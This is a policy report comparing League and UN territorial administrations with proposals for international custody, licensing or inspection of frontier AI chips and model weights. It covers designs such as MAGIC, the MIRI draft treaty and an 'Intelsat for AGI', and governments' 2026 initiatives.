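# What International Territorial Administrations Teach About International Control of Frontier AI

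## What territorial administrations were and what they were for

In an international territorial administration, an international body wholly or largely governs a territory instead of a state. The League of Nations, the organisation of states founded after the First World War, governed the Saar coalfield on the Franco-German border from 1920 to 1935. The United Nations, which replaced the League after 1945, later governed West New Guinea, Eastern Slavonia, Kosovo and East Timor, and took over part of the government of Cambodia. International officials have levied taxes, written laws, set up courts and commanded police. They have most often governed because several parties claimed the territory and none would leave it to another. A transitional administration is one that is due to end once a stated political outcome is reached, such as independence or a return to a neighbouring state.

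Several authors have proposed that an international body, rather than companies or individual states, should hold the most advanced AI models or the chips they run on. International bodies have little experience holding contested and valuable things on others' behalf, and their administration of territory is the closest precedent.

### Administration, occupation, trusteeship and peacekeeping

The fullest legal definition comes from *Territorial Administration by the United Nations and other International Institutions* (2021), a resolution of the Institute of International Law, an association of international lawyers. The resolution recognises two forms. In a "substitution regime", the international body replaces the state and exercises all powers of public authority. In a "supervisory regime", the state's own institutions still govern, and the international body holds specific powers over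 them to ensure they meet requirements set by international law.

Lawyers disagree about whether supervision should count as territorial administration. Sicilianos's preparatory study for the resolution, *L'administration territoriale par les Nations Unies et d'autres institutions internationales* (2019), describes a narrow approach that includes only cases like Kosovo and East Timor, where the UN stood in for a state. He prefers a wider usage that also includes Bosnia, where an international High Representative has supervised a functioning state since 1995. The wider usage is more helpful for a comparison with AI, because an international body could either supervise a model's owner or replace it.

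International administrations differ from military occupations in their authority and aims, although the two can look much the same to the people living under them. An occupying army governs land it has taken in a conflict, answers to its own government, and needs nobody's permission to be there. An international administration rests on an agreement between the parties or on a UN decision, and it tends to have a political task. Sicilianos mentions independence, autonomy, reintegration into a state and ethnic reconciliation, and concludes that the rules written for occupying armies suit such aims badly. The Institute of International Law would apply only the rules that protect civilians, by analogy and where no more suitable rule exists.

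Under colonial trusteeship, first through the League of Nations' mandates and then through the UN trusteeship system, a single state governed a territory and answered to the international organisation for its conduct. Britain administered Palestine on these terms, and South Africa administered South West Africa, now Namibia, but neither owned the land. The scheme's weakness showed when a trustee refused to give up control. According to the UN Secretariat's internal survey *Historical precedents for regimes devised to provide varying forms of protection* (2015), the General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate in 1966 and created a UN council to administer the territory in 1967, but South Africa refused to admit the council, which never governed on the ground.

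Ordinary peacekeepers watch a ceasefire or patrol the line between two armies while somebody else runs the schools and the courts, so the Institute of International Law leaves such missions outside its definition. West New Guinea had both kinds of mission in 1962. According to the United Nations survey, UN military observers monitored the ceasefire there between Indonesia and the Netherlands in August and September. The UN then became the territory's government in October, when the Dutch transferred the administration to it.

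### From the Saar to Gaza

States shared the government of contested places long before there was a world organisation to govern them. Sicilianos traces the practice to the Free City of Kraków, which the Congress of Vienna created in 1815 to protect it from the rival claims of great powers. In an essay for Compact, Heather Penatzer, a researcher at Princeton University, points to the Shanghai International Settlement, where a municipal council not attached to any single government came to rule more than a million residents and represent 19 foreign powers. She argues that such zones appear where several powerful states have interests in one place and each finds exclusive control by another unacceptable. She calls them stopgaps, a description that suits the older cases better than East Timor, where the UN took over after Indonesia left and did not have to mediate between great powers.

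After 1919 the victors of the First World War gave the League two problems of the kind Penatzer has in mind. One was the Saar. France had received its coal mines as part of the compensation for the war, but its inhabitants were German. The treaty-makers put the territory under a five-member commission chosen by the League's Council, and promised the inhabitants a vote after fifteen years on which country to join. In January 1935 they chose Germany by an overwhelming majority, while some 3,300 Italian, British, Dutch and Swedish soldiers kept order.

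The other was Danzig (now Gdańsk), a mostly German port that Poland needed for access to the sea. The victors made it a Free City under League protection, with a High Commissioner based there. Sources disagree about how much power he had. Penatzer, in Compact, credits him with ultimate authority and counts more than sixty occasions on which he overruled the local parliament. The United Nations survey describes an official with limited powers, who decided disputes between Poland and the city and could veto certain treaties. It quotes a former deputy head of the League as saying that he had "no single attribute of government". The survey is more reliable because it works from the treaty articles themselves. On its account, Danzig was barely a territorial administration, because the city governed itself, Poland ran its foreign relations, and the League mainly settled disputes between them.

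The UN's first plans were for permanent arrangements. The Security Council was to guarantee a Free Territory of Trieste, which Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, and the UN was to administer Jerusalem as a separate international city. Neither regime ever began operating. The first UN body to govern a territory took over West New Guinea from the Netherlands and handed it to Indonesia seven months later.

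Within eight years of the end of the Cold War, international officials had taken on governing roles in Cambodia, Bosnia, Eastern Slavonia, Kosovo and East Timor. *International Governance of War-Torn Territories*, a book about the last four, ranks these missions among the boldest attempts by third parties to settle conflicts inside states. No comparable mission followed for two decades, until Gaza, where a "Board of Peace" chaired by the American president oversees a committee of Palestinian administrators.

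The aims differed from place to place, but Sicilianos, following the legal scholar Ralph Wilde, finds two underlying problems. The first is sovereignty, where nobody can agree who should rule, as in the Saar and West New Guinea. The second is governance, where everyone knows who the local rulers are but outsiders do not trust them to rule acceptably. Bosnia was mostly a governance problem, and Kosovo had both. Arguments about AI involve the same two problems, since people who agree on who should own the most capable models may still distrust what the owner will do with them.

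### How the Security Council creates a mission

Most of the modern missions get their legal authority from the UN Security Council, which has fifteen members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia (which holds the former Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, any non-procedural decision needs nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In long-standing practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but it can veto the decision by voting against it.

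The Council can act on a request or on its own initiative. In the first case the parties to a conflict sign an agreement asking for an administration, and the Council gives effect to it. Sicilianos finds that most administrations began this way, with the full consent of those concerned. In the second case the Council relies on Chapter VII of the Charter, the part on threats to peace. The steps are these:

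- Under Article 39, the Council determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists.
- Under Article 41, it may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications.
- Under Article 42, it may authorise military action if it considers those measures inadequate.

All UN members have promised in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 2(7) normally keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Together, these articles let the Council impose obligations on a government that objects.

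Chapter VII of the UN Charter does not mention governing territory. Lawyers infer the power from the Security Council's general authority to restore peace. The Institute of International Law accepts this inference but says the Council may not use the power to decide a territory's future permanently. In practice, an administration can rest on both consent and Chapter VII. Croatia and the local Serb authorities asked for a UN administration of Eastern Slavonia in an agreement of November 1995, and the Council still invoked Chapter VII when it created the mission two months later. The resolution meant the mission's orders would still have legal force if one of the signatories withdrew its consent.

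Administrations can also originate outside the Council. The General Assembly authorised the West New Guinea mission, and the 1995 Dayton peace agreement created Bosnia's High Representative in an annex, which the Council then endorsed. PILPG's *Ukraine Drafting Notes*, a guide for negotiators considering such a body for occupied parts of Ukraine, also lists regional organisations and coalitions of states as possible founders. The guide favours the Council for the legitimacy it brings, but warns that consensus there "may be exceedingly difficult" to obtain.

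East Timor shows how these missions were usually set up. On 4 October 1999, five weeks after the East Timorese voted for independence from Indonesia and militias responded with violence, the UN Secretary-General sent the Security Council a report proposing a mission. On 25 October the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 1272 (1999) on the situation in East Timor*. The Council found a threat to peace, invoked Chapter VII, and gave the new mission tasks ranging from keeping order to preparing the territory for self-government. It authorised up to 8,950 troops, 200 military observers and 1,640 police. Such a text is called the mission's mandate, and it both grants and limits the mission's powers.

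A mandate also sets how long a mission lasts. The Council created the Kosovo mission for an initial period of twelve months, after which the mission would continue unless the Council voted to end it. Four months later, the Council created the East Timor mission for an initial period ending on 31 January 2001, so it had to vote again to keep that mission going.

The Secretary-General then appoints a special representative to run the mission. In most UN missions, the representative is roughly a diplomat. In East Timor he was also Transitional Administrator, and the UN Security Council approved giving him power to enact new laws and to amend, suspend or repeal old ones. By July 2000, according to a United Nations (2000) progress report, he had formed a cabinet of four East Timorese and four senior UN staff. He chaired it and kept "full responsibility" for the territory.

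### How far the powers reached

Cambodia and East Timor are at opposite ends of the range. In Cambodia, four factions had signed a peace agreement in Paris in 1991, and the existing government had working ministries, which the UN left in place. The UN mission organised the election and had the right to supervise or control the ministries in the five fields that could most easily sway it (foreign affairs, defence, finance, public security and information). These powers were considerable on paper. Penatzer notes in Compact that the head of the mission, Yasushi Akashi, could reassign or remove Cambodian officials, and she even calls his powers despotic. But Cambodian officials still did the ministries' daily work, and most had served the existing government for years.

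The Indonesian administration had left East Timor, and no local state had yet replaced it. The UN Security Council therefore gave its mission "all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice". UN staff had to set up a finance ministry rather than supervise an existing one.

The table gives the main cases. For the Saar, Danzig, Trieste, West New Guinea and Eastern Slavonia it follows the United Nations survey.

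| Territory | Dates | Legal basis | Powers of the international body | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saar | 1920–1935 | Treaty of Versailles | All powers of government, held by a League commission | Inhabitants voted to join Germany |
| Danzig | 1920–1939 | Treaty of Versailles; 1920 convention between Danzig and Poland | Settling disputes and vetoing some treaties; the city governed itself | Germany occupied the city |
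| Trieste | 1947–1954, on paper only | Peace treaty with Italy; Security Council Resolution 16 | A governor with emergency powers, answering to the Council | The Council never managed to appoint a governor; Italy and Yugoslavia each took a zone |
| West New Guinea | October 1962–May 1963 | Agreement between the Netherlands and Indonesia; General Assembly Resolution 1752 | Full authority to administer | The UN transferred the territory to Indonesia |
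| Cambodia | 1992–1993 | Paris agreements of 1991; Security Council Resolution 745 | Supervision or control of ministries in five fields; running the election | An elected Cambodian government took over |
| Bosnia | 1995 onwards | Dayton agreement, Annex 10; Resolution 1031 (Chapter VII) | Supervision of a state; from 1997, imposing laws and dismissing officials | Began with no end date; still in place after thirty years |
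| Eastern Slavonia | January 1996–January 1998 | Agreement between Croatia and local Serbs; Resolution 1037 (Chapter VII) | Government of the region | Croatia resumed control |
| Brčko (a district of Bosnia) | 1997–2012 | Arbitration under the Dayton agreement | A supervisor able to override local authorities | Supervision suspended, not abolished |
| Kosovo | 1999 onwards | Resolution 1244 (Chapter VII) | All legislative and executive authority at first | Kosovo declared independence in 2008; the mission remains, with minor functions |
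| East Timor | October 1999–May 2002 | Resolution 1272 (Chapter VII) | All legislative and executive authority | Independence |
| Gaza | 2026 onwards | US peace plan; Resolution 2803 | Oversight of a Palestinian committee by the Board of Peace | Under way |

The breadth of a body's powers does not reliably predict how long it stays. The UN held full authority in West New Guinea and left after seven months. The post of High Representative in Bosnia has only ever been supervisory, but it has lasted longer than any other in the table.

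### Frontier AI, model weights and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier moves quickly, so a model that belongs to it one year may be ordinary the next. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models.

The core of such a model is a very long list of numbers. Before training, the numbers are close to random. A training program then feeds the model passages of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for useful answers or for completing tasks. The final numbers, called the model weights, hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without its maker's permission.

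Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Many companies therefore keep their weights on guarded servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies afterward.

Compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres holding them, that developers use to train and run models. The chips do vast numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, for weeks or months. Running a single copy of the finished model takes far fewer and can require only a few servers, but serving millions of customers also takes whole data centres.

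The argument that control of chips gives control of models starts from the fact that nobody can train or run a frontier model without compute. Compute is much harder to hide than a file. A large data centre draws as much electricity as a town, and an inspector can count the chips inside. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the largest share, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. An authority that held the chips, or decided who could buy them, could in principle decide which models get built.

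Controlling chips does more to govern the training of new frontier models than the use of those already in circulation, because a thief with stolen weights needs only the modest hardware to run a model, not the hardware to train one. Some proposals would therefore put the weights under international control as well. Any fixed limit on chips also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute.

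An international body that took possession of AI weights or chips would be holding something valuable that its members did not trust one another to hold, roughly as the League and the UN did with land. The question is how much we can learn from their territorial administrations about when such a body gets hold of what it is meant to govern, whether it can govern without its members blocking it or its subjects taking it over, and how it gives up its powers. Another question is how much of that record applies to model weights, since land stays in place but anyone with access to a file can copy it.

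## What custody of frontier AI would mean and who has proposed it

People use "international control of AI" to describe proposals that differ as much as the League of Nations' role in Danzig, where it settled disputes, differed from the UN's role in East Timor, where it held full governing power. The proposals are easier to compare when ranked by how much the international body could do on its own authority.

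### A scale of control

Seven arrangements cover the range. Each gives the body a power that the one before it lacks.

1. Shared standards. The body publishes common tests and danger thresholds, so governments can compare results from different countries. It cannot find out whether anyone follows them.
2. Inspection. The body's staff can enter data centres, count chips, examine records of what the chips have done, and report what they find. They depend on others to act on the report.
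3. Licensing. The body can refuse permission before a developer trains or releases a model, which makes going ahead unlawful. It cannot physically stop a developer who is willing to break the law.
4. Joint off-switches. The body, or a group of its members, can shut chips down whatever their operator wants. It can end a use but cannot put the chips to a different one.
5. Custody of chips. The body possesses the chips and decides who uses them and for what, so it can give computing time to one project and withhold it from another. It has no hold on a model whose weights somebody has copied to chips elsewhere.
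6. Custody of weights. The body possesses every usable copy of a model and decides who may run it, alter it or copy it. Others with enough chips can still train a rival.
7. Monopoly on development. Nobody else may build a frontier model, so the body also decides which models get built, how fast, and whether to build any at all.

States need not adopt these measures in order. They could fit off-switches to chips without a licensing system, and a body could hold one model's weights while firms kept nearly all the world's chips. But a body with a monopoly would need inspections to tell whether somebody was secretly building a rival.

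Custody of a model's weights has to begin before they get out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run). Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement could no longer stop people from using them and could at most stop people from training them much further.

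### Two hard cases

Custody of frontier AI would mean that a body has physical and legal possession of it and decides how it may be used. Some proposals include only part of this.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, firms would still own their chips, but inspectors would monitor them. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which it describes as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the monitoring. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip released in 2022) would have to be in a facility declared to that body. States would update their registers of chips every 90 days. The technical body would have to approve every transfer of chips and oversee the destruction of broken ones. The treaty would ban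 training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

The limit of sixteen chips follows from the speed of an H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at low numerical precision and half its peak rate. Sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, enough to reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Somebody with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore carry out a run that required approval without getting it, but would need about two years for a forbidden one.

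Under these rules an owner could not move, scrap or freely use its own chips. But Scher and colleagues say that large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Firms with smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. The technical body could forbid some uses, but the firm would choose among the rest and run the building. If its government expelled the inspectors, the firm would still have the chips.

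The MIRI draft therefore combines inspection with licensing but stops short of custody. In territorial administration terms, it is a supervisory regime in which the owner takes the place of the local government. Scher and colleagues think the US Constitution might permit the American government to take chips from unwilling firms by compulsory purchase. Even then, the regime would remain supervisory, because the US government would hold the chips rather than the coalition.

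Weights split into encrypted shares are harder to classify. The idea comes from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He would encrypt the weights of a jointly built model and give each of nine founding states a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

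Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic technique, could do this. The developers encrypt the weights with a secret number, the key. They then choose a random polynomial of degree five whose curve crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and give each state a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six states could combine their points to work out the curve and therefore the key. Five states would learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is such a curve through their five points.

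This arrangement meets the definition of custody while the model is in storage. The founders possess a usable copy only jointly, and MacAskill's draft treaty makes the joint organisation the legal owner. To run the model on ordinary chips, however, the founders must decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the data centre might then copy them. Custody of a running model therefore depends on who controls the chips. The company that trained the model might also have kept a copy. MacAskill proposes the measure only "if technically feasible", and he adds off-switches at the data centres.

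### Who would hold what

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the earliest and most complete of the main designs. It proposes a treaty creating a single facility, cut off from the internet and among the most secure on Earth. Only this facility could train models above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs elsewhere, and would restrict exports of AI chips to states that stayed out of the treaty or broke its rules. The facility would have to be on neutral ground, for example in Singapore, chosen for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

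MAGIC's staff would first try to match the abilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe, and would move on to stronger models only if that succeeded. Member states would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether states would accept the ban on rival projects. They acknowledge that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might work better than a single site, though it would be less secure.

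MacAskill calls his version "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium of states that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding states, rather than at a neutral site. The United States would hold just over half the votes, and the project would contract development to one or more companies.

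Leaders of all nine founding states would have access to the off-switches. MacAskill wants the off-switches and split weights to guard against the project's largest member seizing the data centres after the project had built AGI. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its approval and under oversight to verify that the model would not become able to meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so private firms could keep building many models that MAGIC would confine to its own facility. Countries outside the project that refrained from such training would receive a share of its profits and access to some of its models, while those that did not would be shut out of trade in AI.

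The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same threshold as MAGIC, 10²⁴ FLOP, but would ban everyone from building systems above it, except those the technical body judged safe. It mentions a jointly monitored development project only as one condition that might someday justify lifting the ban.

Another proposal, posted on an online forum in 2026, would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). States would gather most frontier chips in a few secure sites, beginning with existing data centres, and advanced development could take place only there, under the organisation's supervision. The IOCCR would have custody of the chips and could cut off a state that broke the rules. A minority of member states could also shut the chips down without the IOCCR's agreement, and a state with the means could destroy a site by force as a last resort. As trust grew,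 states would regain control of more of the computing power for approved uses.

The fifth design is meant to build frontier AI more than to restrain it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, was published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The bridge powers would pool chips, researchers and data in a few core facilities and build their own frontier models. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The partnership would have no authority over anyone else's models, and roughly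 nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity would lie outside it. The design shows that a group of states can have joint custody of frontier models without having a monopoly on them.

| Design | What the body would hold | Where | By what right | Furthest point on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The chips and weights for all frontier development | One facility on neutral ground | Treaty banning rival projects | Monopoly |
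| Intelsat for AGI | The project's models, with the weights split among the founders | Data centres in the founding states, half the compute in the US | Treaty and members' investment | Monopoly above 10²⁷ FLOP, with exceptions by approval |
| MIRI draft | Nothing; it would monitor chips that firms own | Declared facilities in each member state | Treaty led by the US and China | Licensing |
| IOCCR | Most frontier chips | A few secure sites | Agreement among states | Monopoly, with off-switches in members' hands |
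| Oxford blueprint | Pooled computing capacity and the models built with it | A few core facilities in member states | Members' contributions | Custody of its own models only |

### Custody or inspection

Hausenloy and colleagues argue for custody because a model may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so an audit of the finished product could come too late. Overseers would need to watch the whole process and be able to abort it, so they conclude that development must take place in one central facility. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion goes further than it has to. The MIRI draft requires approval before a large training run begins and stations inspectors with the chips during the run, while the firm still owns everything.

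The case for custody is stronger once a breach is discovered. An inspector can report that a firm or a government is breaking the rules, but the rule-breaker still has the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a state which openly renounced their agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it, whereas a state with no chips and no chip factories might need a decade or more to catch up. They accept this risk because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI, and they rely on other states being ready to intervene.

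Whether custody would do better depends on where the chips are. An international body with a data centre on American soil has no army to keep the American government out. If that government seized the building, it would have the chips, regardless of who legally owned them. MacAskill's extra precautions address this danger. If they worked, a government that seized one of his data centres could not read the stored files, and others could switch off the chips. Custody of chips alone therefore adds less to inspection than it first appears to, and most of the added protection comes from the off-switches and the split weights.

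Another argument for custody is that inspection can establish whether a model is dangerous but leaves the owner and its home government to decide who may use it. On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after a US export-control decision. In a written answer to the Dutch parliament that August, state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access because of a purely American decision, in which Europe had no say and no right of appeal. An international custodian could decide who gets access under common rules. But a country worried mainly about losing access could join a partnership like the one in the Oxford blueprint and hold a model of its own, without a world custodian.

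MacAskill's main reason for an international project is the race between developers. If one project had a monopoly, even a short one, it could slow down at the most dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. It would have more time to deal with misalignment, the problem of models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Scher and colleagues also want that time but would not use it to build. They think nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align very advanced AI with human values. A joint project would face the same unsolved problem as the companies it replaced, and common ownership would not make its models safer.

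People who favor regulated private development of AI object that a central project would concentrate power. Forethought's note lists abuse of that power and less innovation as risks, and MacAskill is not confident that a central project would be better than well-regulated private development. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single institution.

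Inspection also has a longer record than custody. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, which their owners keep. Scher and colleagues cite this as proof that such monitoring is feasible, but warn that it does not prove monitoring is effective. Four countries still obtained nuclear weapons under this system: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

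Technical progress would make both inspection and custody of chips less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as much after three years, and a cluster too small to attract notice could do what once took a large data centre. They would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as chips, though they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea.

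The choice between inspection and custody depends largely on how much time would pass between the discovery of a breach and serious harm. With a year, inspectors could report the breach and governments could apply sanctions, as they do with nuclear programmes, but with only a week, nobody could act in time unless they already held the weights or an off-switch. Nobody has good evidence on how long the interval would be, and supporters of the two approaches make different guesses.

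### What governments had asked for by December 2026

None of the main government initiatives of autumn 2026 proposed custody. The most far-reaching was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September with the signatures of leaders and ministers from twenty states and of the President of the European Commission. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds.

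That institution would reach inspection on the scale of control. The call does not propose letting it refuse permission for a model, let alone possess one. The states with the most to hand over also did not sign. When the Dutch government released the text a day later, the number of signatories had risen to 21 countries, but as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he hoped to broker his own global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

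Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, went a little further by proposing a "technology stability" body that would help to set constraints as well as norms, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026). In November, Canada joined France, four other states and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, in the Paris call. Its text, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It leaves oversight with "competent national authorities" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which would be hard to reconcile with a world monopoly.

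The two leading AI powers agreed on much less. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet in November. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes the summit as one without major breakthroughs. The talks had not yet taken place on 17 November, and EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments have not yet agreed on shared standards either. In the United States, President Trump had brought technology executives together in September to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation,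 according to The Brussels Times in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. They might begin with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, The Express Tribune reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He repeated the appeal the next day before the Security Council, which had once created the governments of Kosovo and East Timor. There he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

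According to The Brussels Times, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposed one. A slowdown would not in itself require any company to hand over its chips or model weights.

A side proposal at the Barbados summit came closer to common possession than any of these initiatives did otherwise. Participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of AI chips, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The pools would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, but the chips that train frontier models would stay with their present owners.

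## The argument from territories to AI, premise by premise

Anyone who expects the history of Kosovo or East Timor to teach us something about an AI custodian is relying on an argument like this:

1. A custodian of frontier AI would, like a territorial administration, hold something contested for parties who distrust one another.
2. The administrations succeeded or failed because of features of that arrangement, such as who had consented to it, who could block it and how it was due to end.
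3. An AI custodian would have the same features.
4. The record of the administrations therefore predicts how an AI custodian would fare.

The last step is a conclusion, but someone could accept the other three and still reject it, so it needs its own defence.

### Who has made the comparison

No published work appears to make this argument in full. Researchers looking for precedents have turned most often to nuclear technology, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. It also lists other institutions that researchers have taken as models, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the physics laboratory CERN, but no territorial administrations.

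Two authors have come close to making this argument. Renčelj (2019), in *The Role of International Territorial Administration in (Semi) Permanent Lunar Presence*, extends the model from inhabited land to the Moon, but not to AI. Damodaran (2025), in *The Opportunity in the Storm*, proposes treating AI as a global commons and giving the UN's Trusteeship Council a new role. But that council supervised the states that governed colonies rather than governing any itself.

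Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, is the person best placed to make the comparison. His Just Security biography lists *You, the People* (2004), a standard study of transitional administration, and *We, the Robots?* (2021), a book on regulating AI.

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. As in the nuclear bargain, states would get help with beneficial uses in return for accepting limits on dangerous ones. The agency would uphold a few red lines against weapons without meaningful human control, systems that nobody could contain, and systems that nobody could trace to a responsible owner, operator or manufacturer. It would also gather information about rogue systems and receive warnings of emergencies. States would handle enforcement. Chesterman accepts this weakness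 to keep membership wide, since stronger institutions attract fewer members.

Chesterman's view of the agency's prospects has shifted. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he saw no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. Two months later, China formally proposed a dedicated AI institution, the first major power to do so according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for the agency again, saying that it would not license every model and could begin with a coalition of willing states.

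None of these three pieces mentions Kosovo, East Timor or transitional administration. Chesterman comes closest in 2021, when he remarks that an AI emergency might justify action by the Security Council, which created the missions he had studied. A plausible reason for the omission is that the agency he proposes would set rules and share information while owners kept their models, so it would not hold anything itself. Any inference from a territory to AI that this report does not attribute to an author is therefore its own, and no critic has yet tested it in print.

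### Whether frontier AI is contested in the same way

In the Saar and West New Guinea, two states wanted the same land. With AI, nobody seriously disputes that the company that trained a model owns its weights. Outsiders worry instead about what the company will do with the model and whether they will have access to it. Chesterman and Hall add that the main divide over AI is between public authorities and private firms, not between East and West. If they are right, a custodian would stand between a few owners and everybody else rather than between two rival claimants.

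This objection limits the premise but does not refute it. The owners of frontier AI are mostly known but distrusted, so Bosnia and Cambodia are closer precedents than the Saar. A single international project would bring back something like a sovereignty dispute, because the United States and China would each fear that the other might control it.

The premise fails outright for designs in which the international body holds nothing, such as Chesterman's agency or the MIRI draft treaty. Nuclear inspection is a better guide to those designs.

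### Whether the arrangement decided the outcomes

Events outside an administration's control may explain its fate better than its design does. Danzig's status ended because Germany invaded, and better-drafted powers for the High Commissioner would not have stopped the German army. The plan for Trieste was far more detailed. Renčelj notes that its statute covered language, the monetary system and even commercial aviation, yet the Free Territory never began to operate because relations between the great powers had worsened.

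The missions in Kosovo and East Timor began in the same year with the same full powers, but only East Timor's mandate would lapse without renewal. The East Timor mission closed within three years, while the Kosovo mission still exists. Politics alone could explain why one lasted longer, because Indonesia had accepted East Timor's vote for independence by the time the mission there began, whereas Serbia and Russia have never accepted Kosovo's independence.

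The best reply is that we can trace how some features worked without relying on the correlation. Under Kosovo's mandate, a permanent member can keep the mission going by vetoing a resolution to end it, whatever the other members want. This power follows from the mandate's text and the Council's voting rules, though a member's reasons for using it are political. The premise is therefore fairly secure for voting rules, expiry dates and legal powers. It is much weaker for vaguer causes such as good leadership or local support, because we cannot separate their effects from those of circumstances with only a dozen or so very different cases.

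### Five differences between territories and AI

The claim that an AI custodian would share the administrations' features is the easiest to attack, because AI differs from land in at least five important ways. Some of these would make the custodian's work easier.

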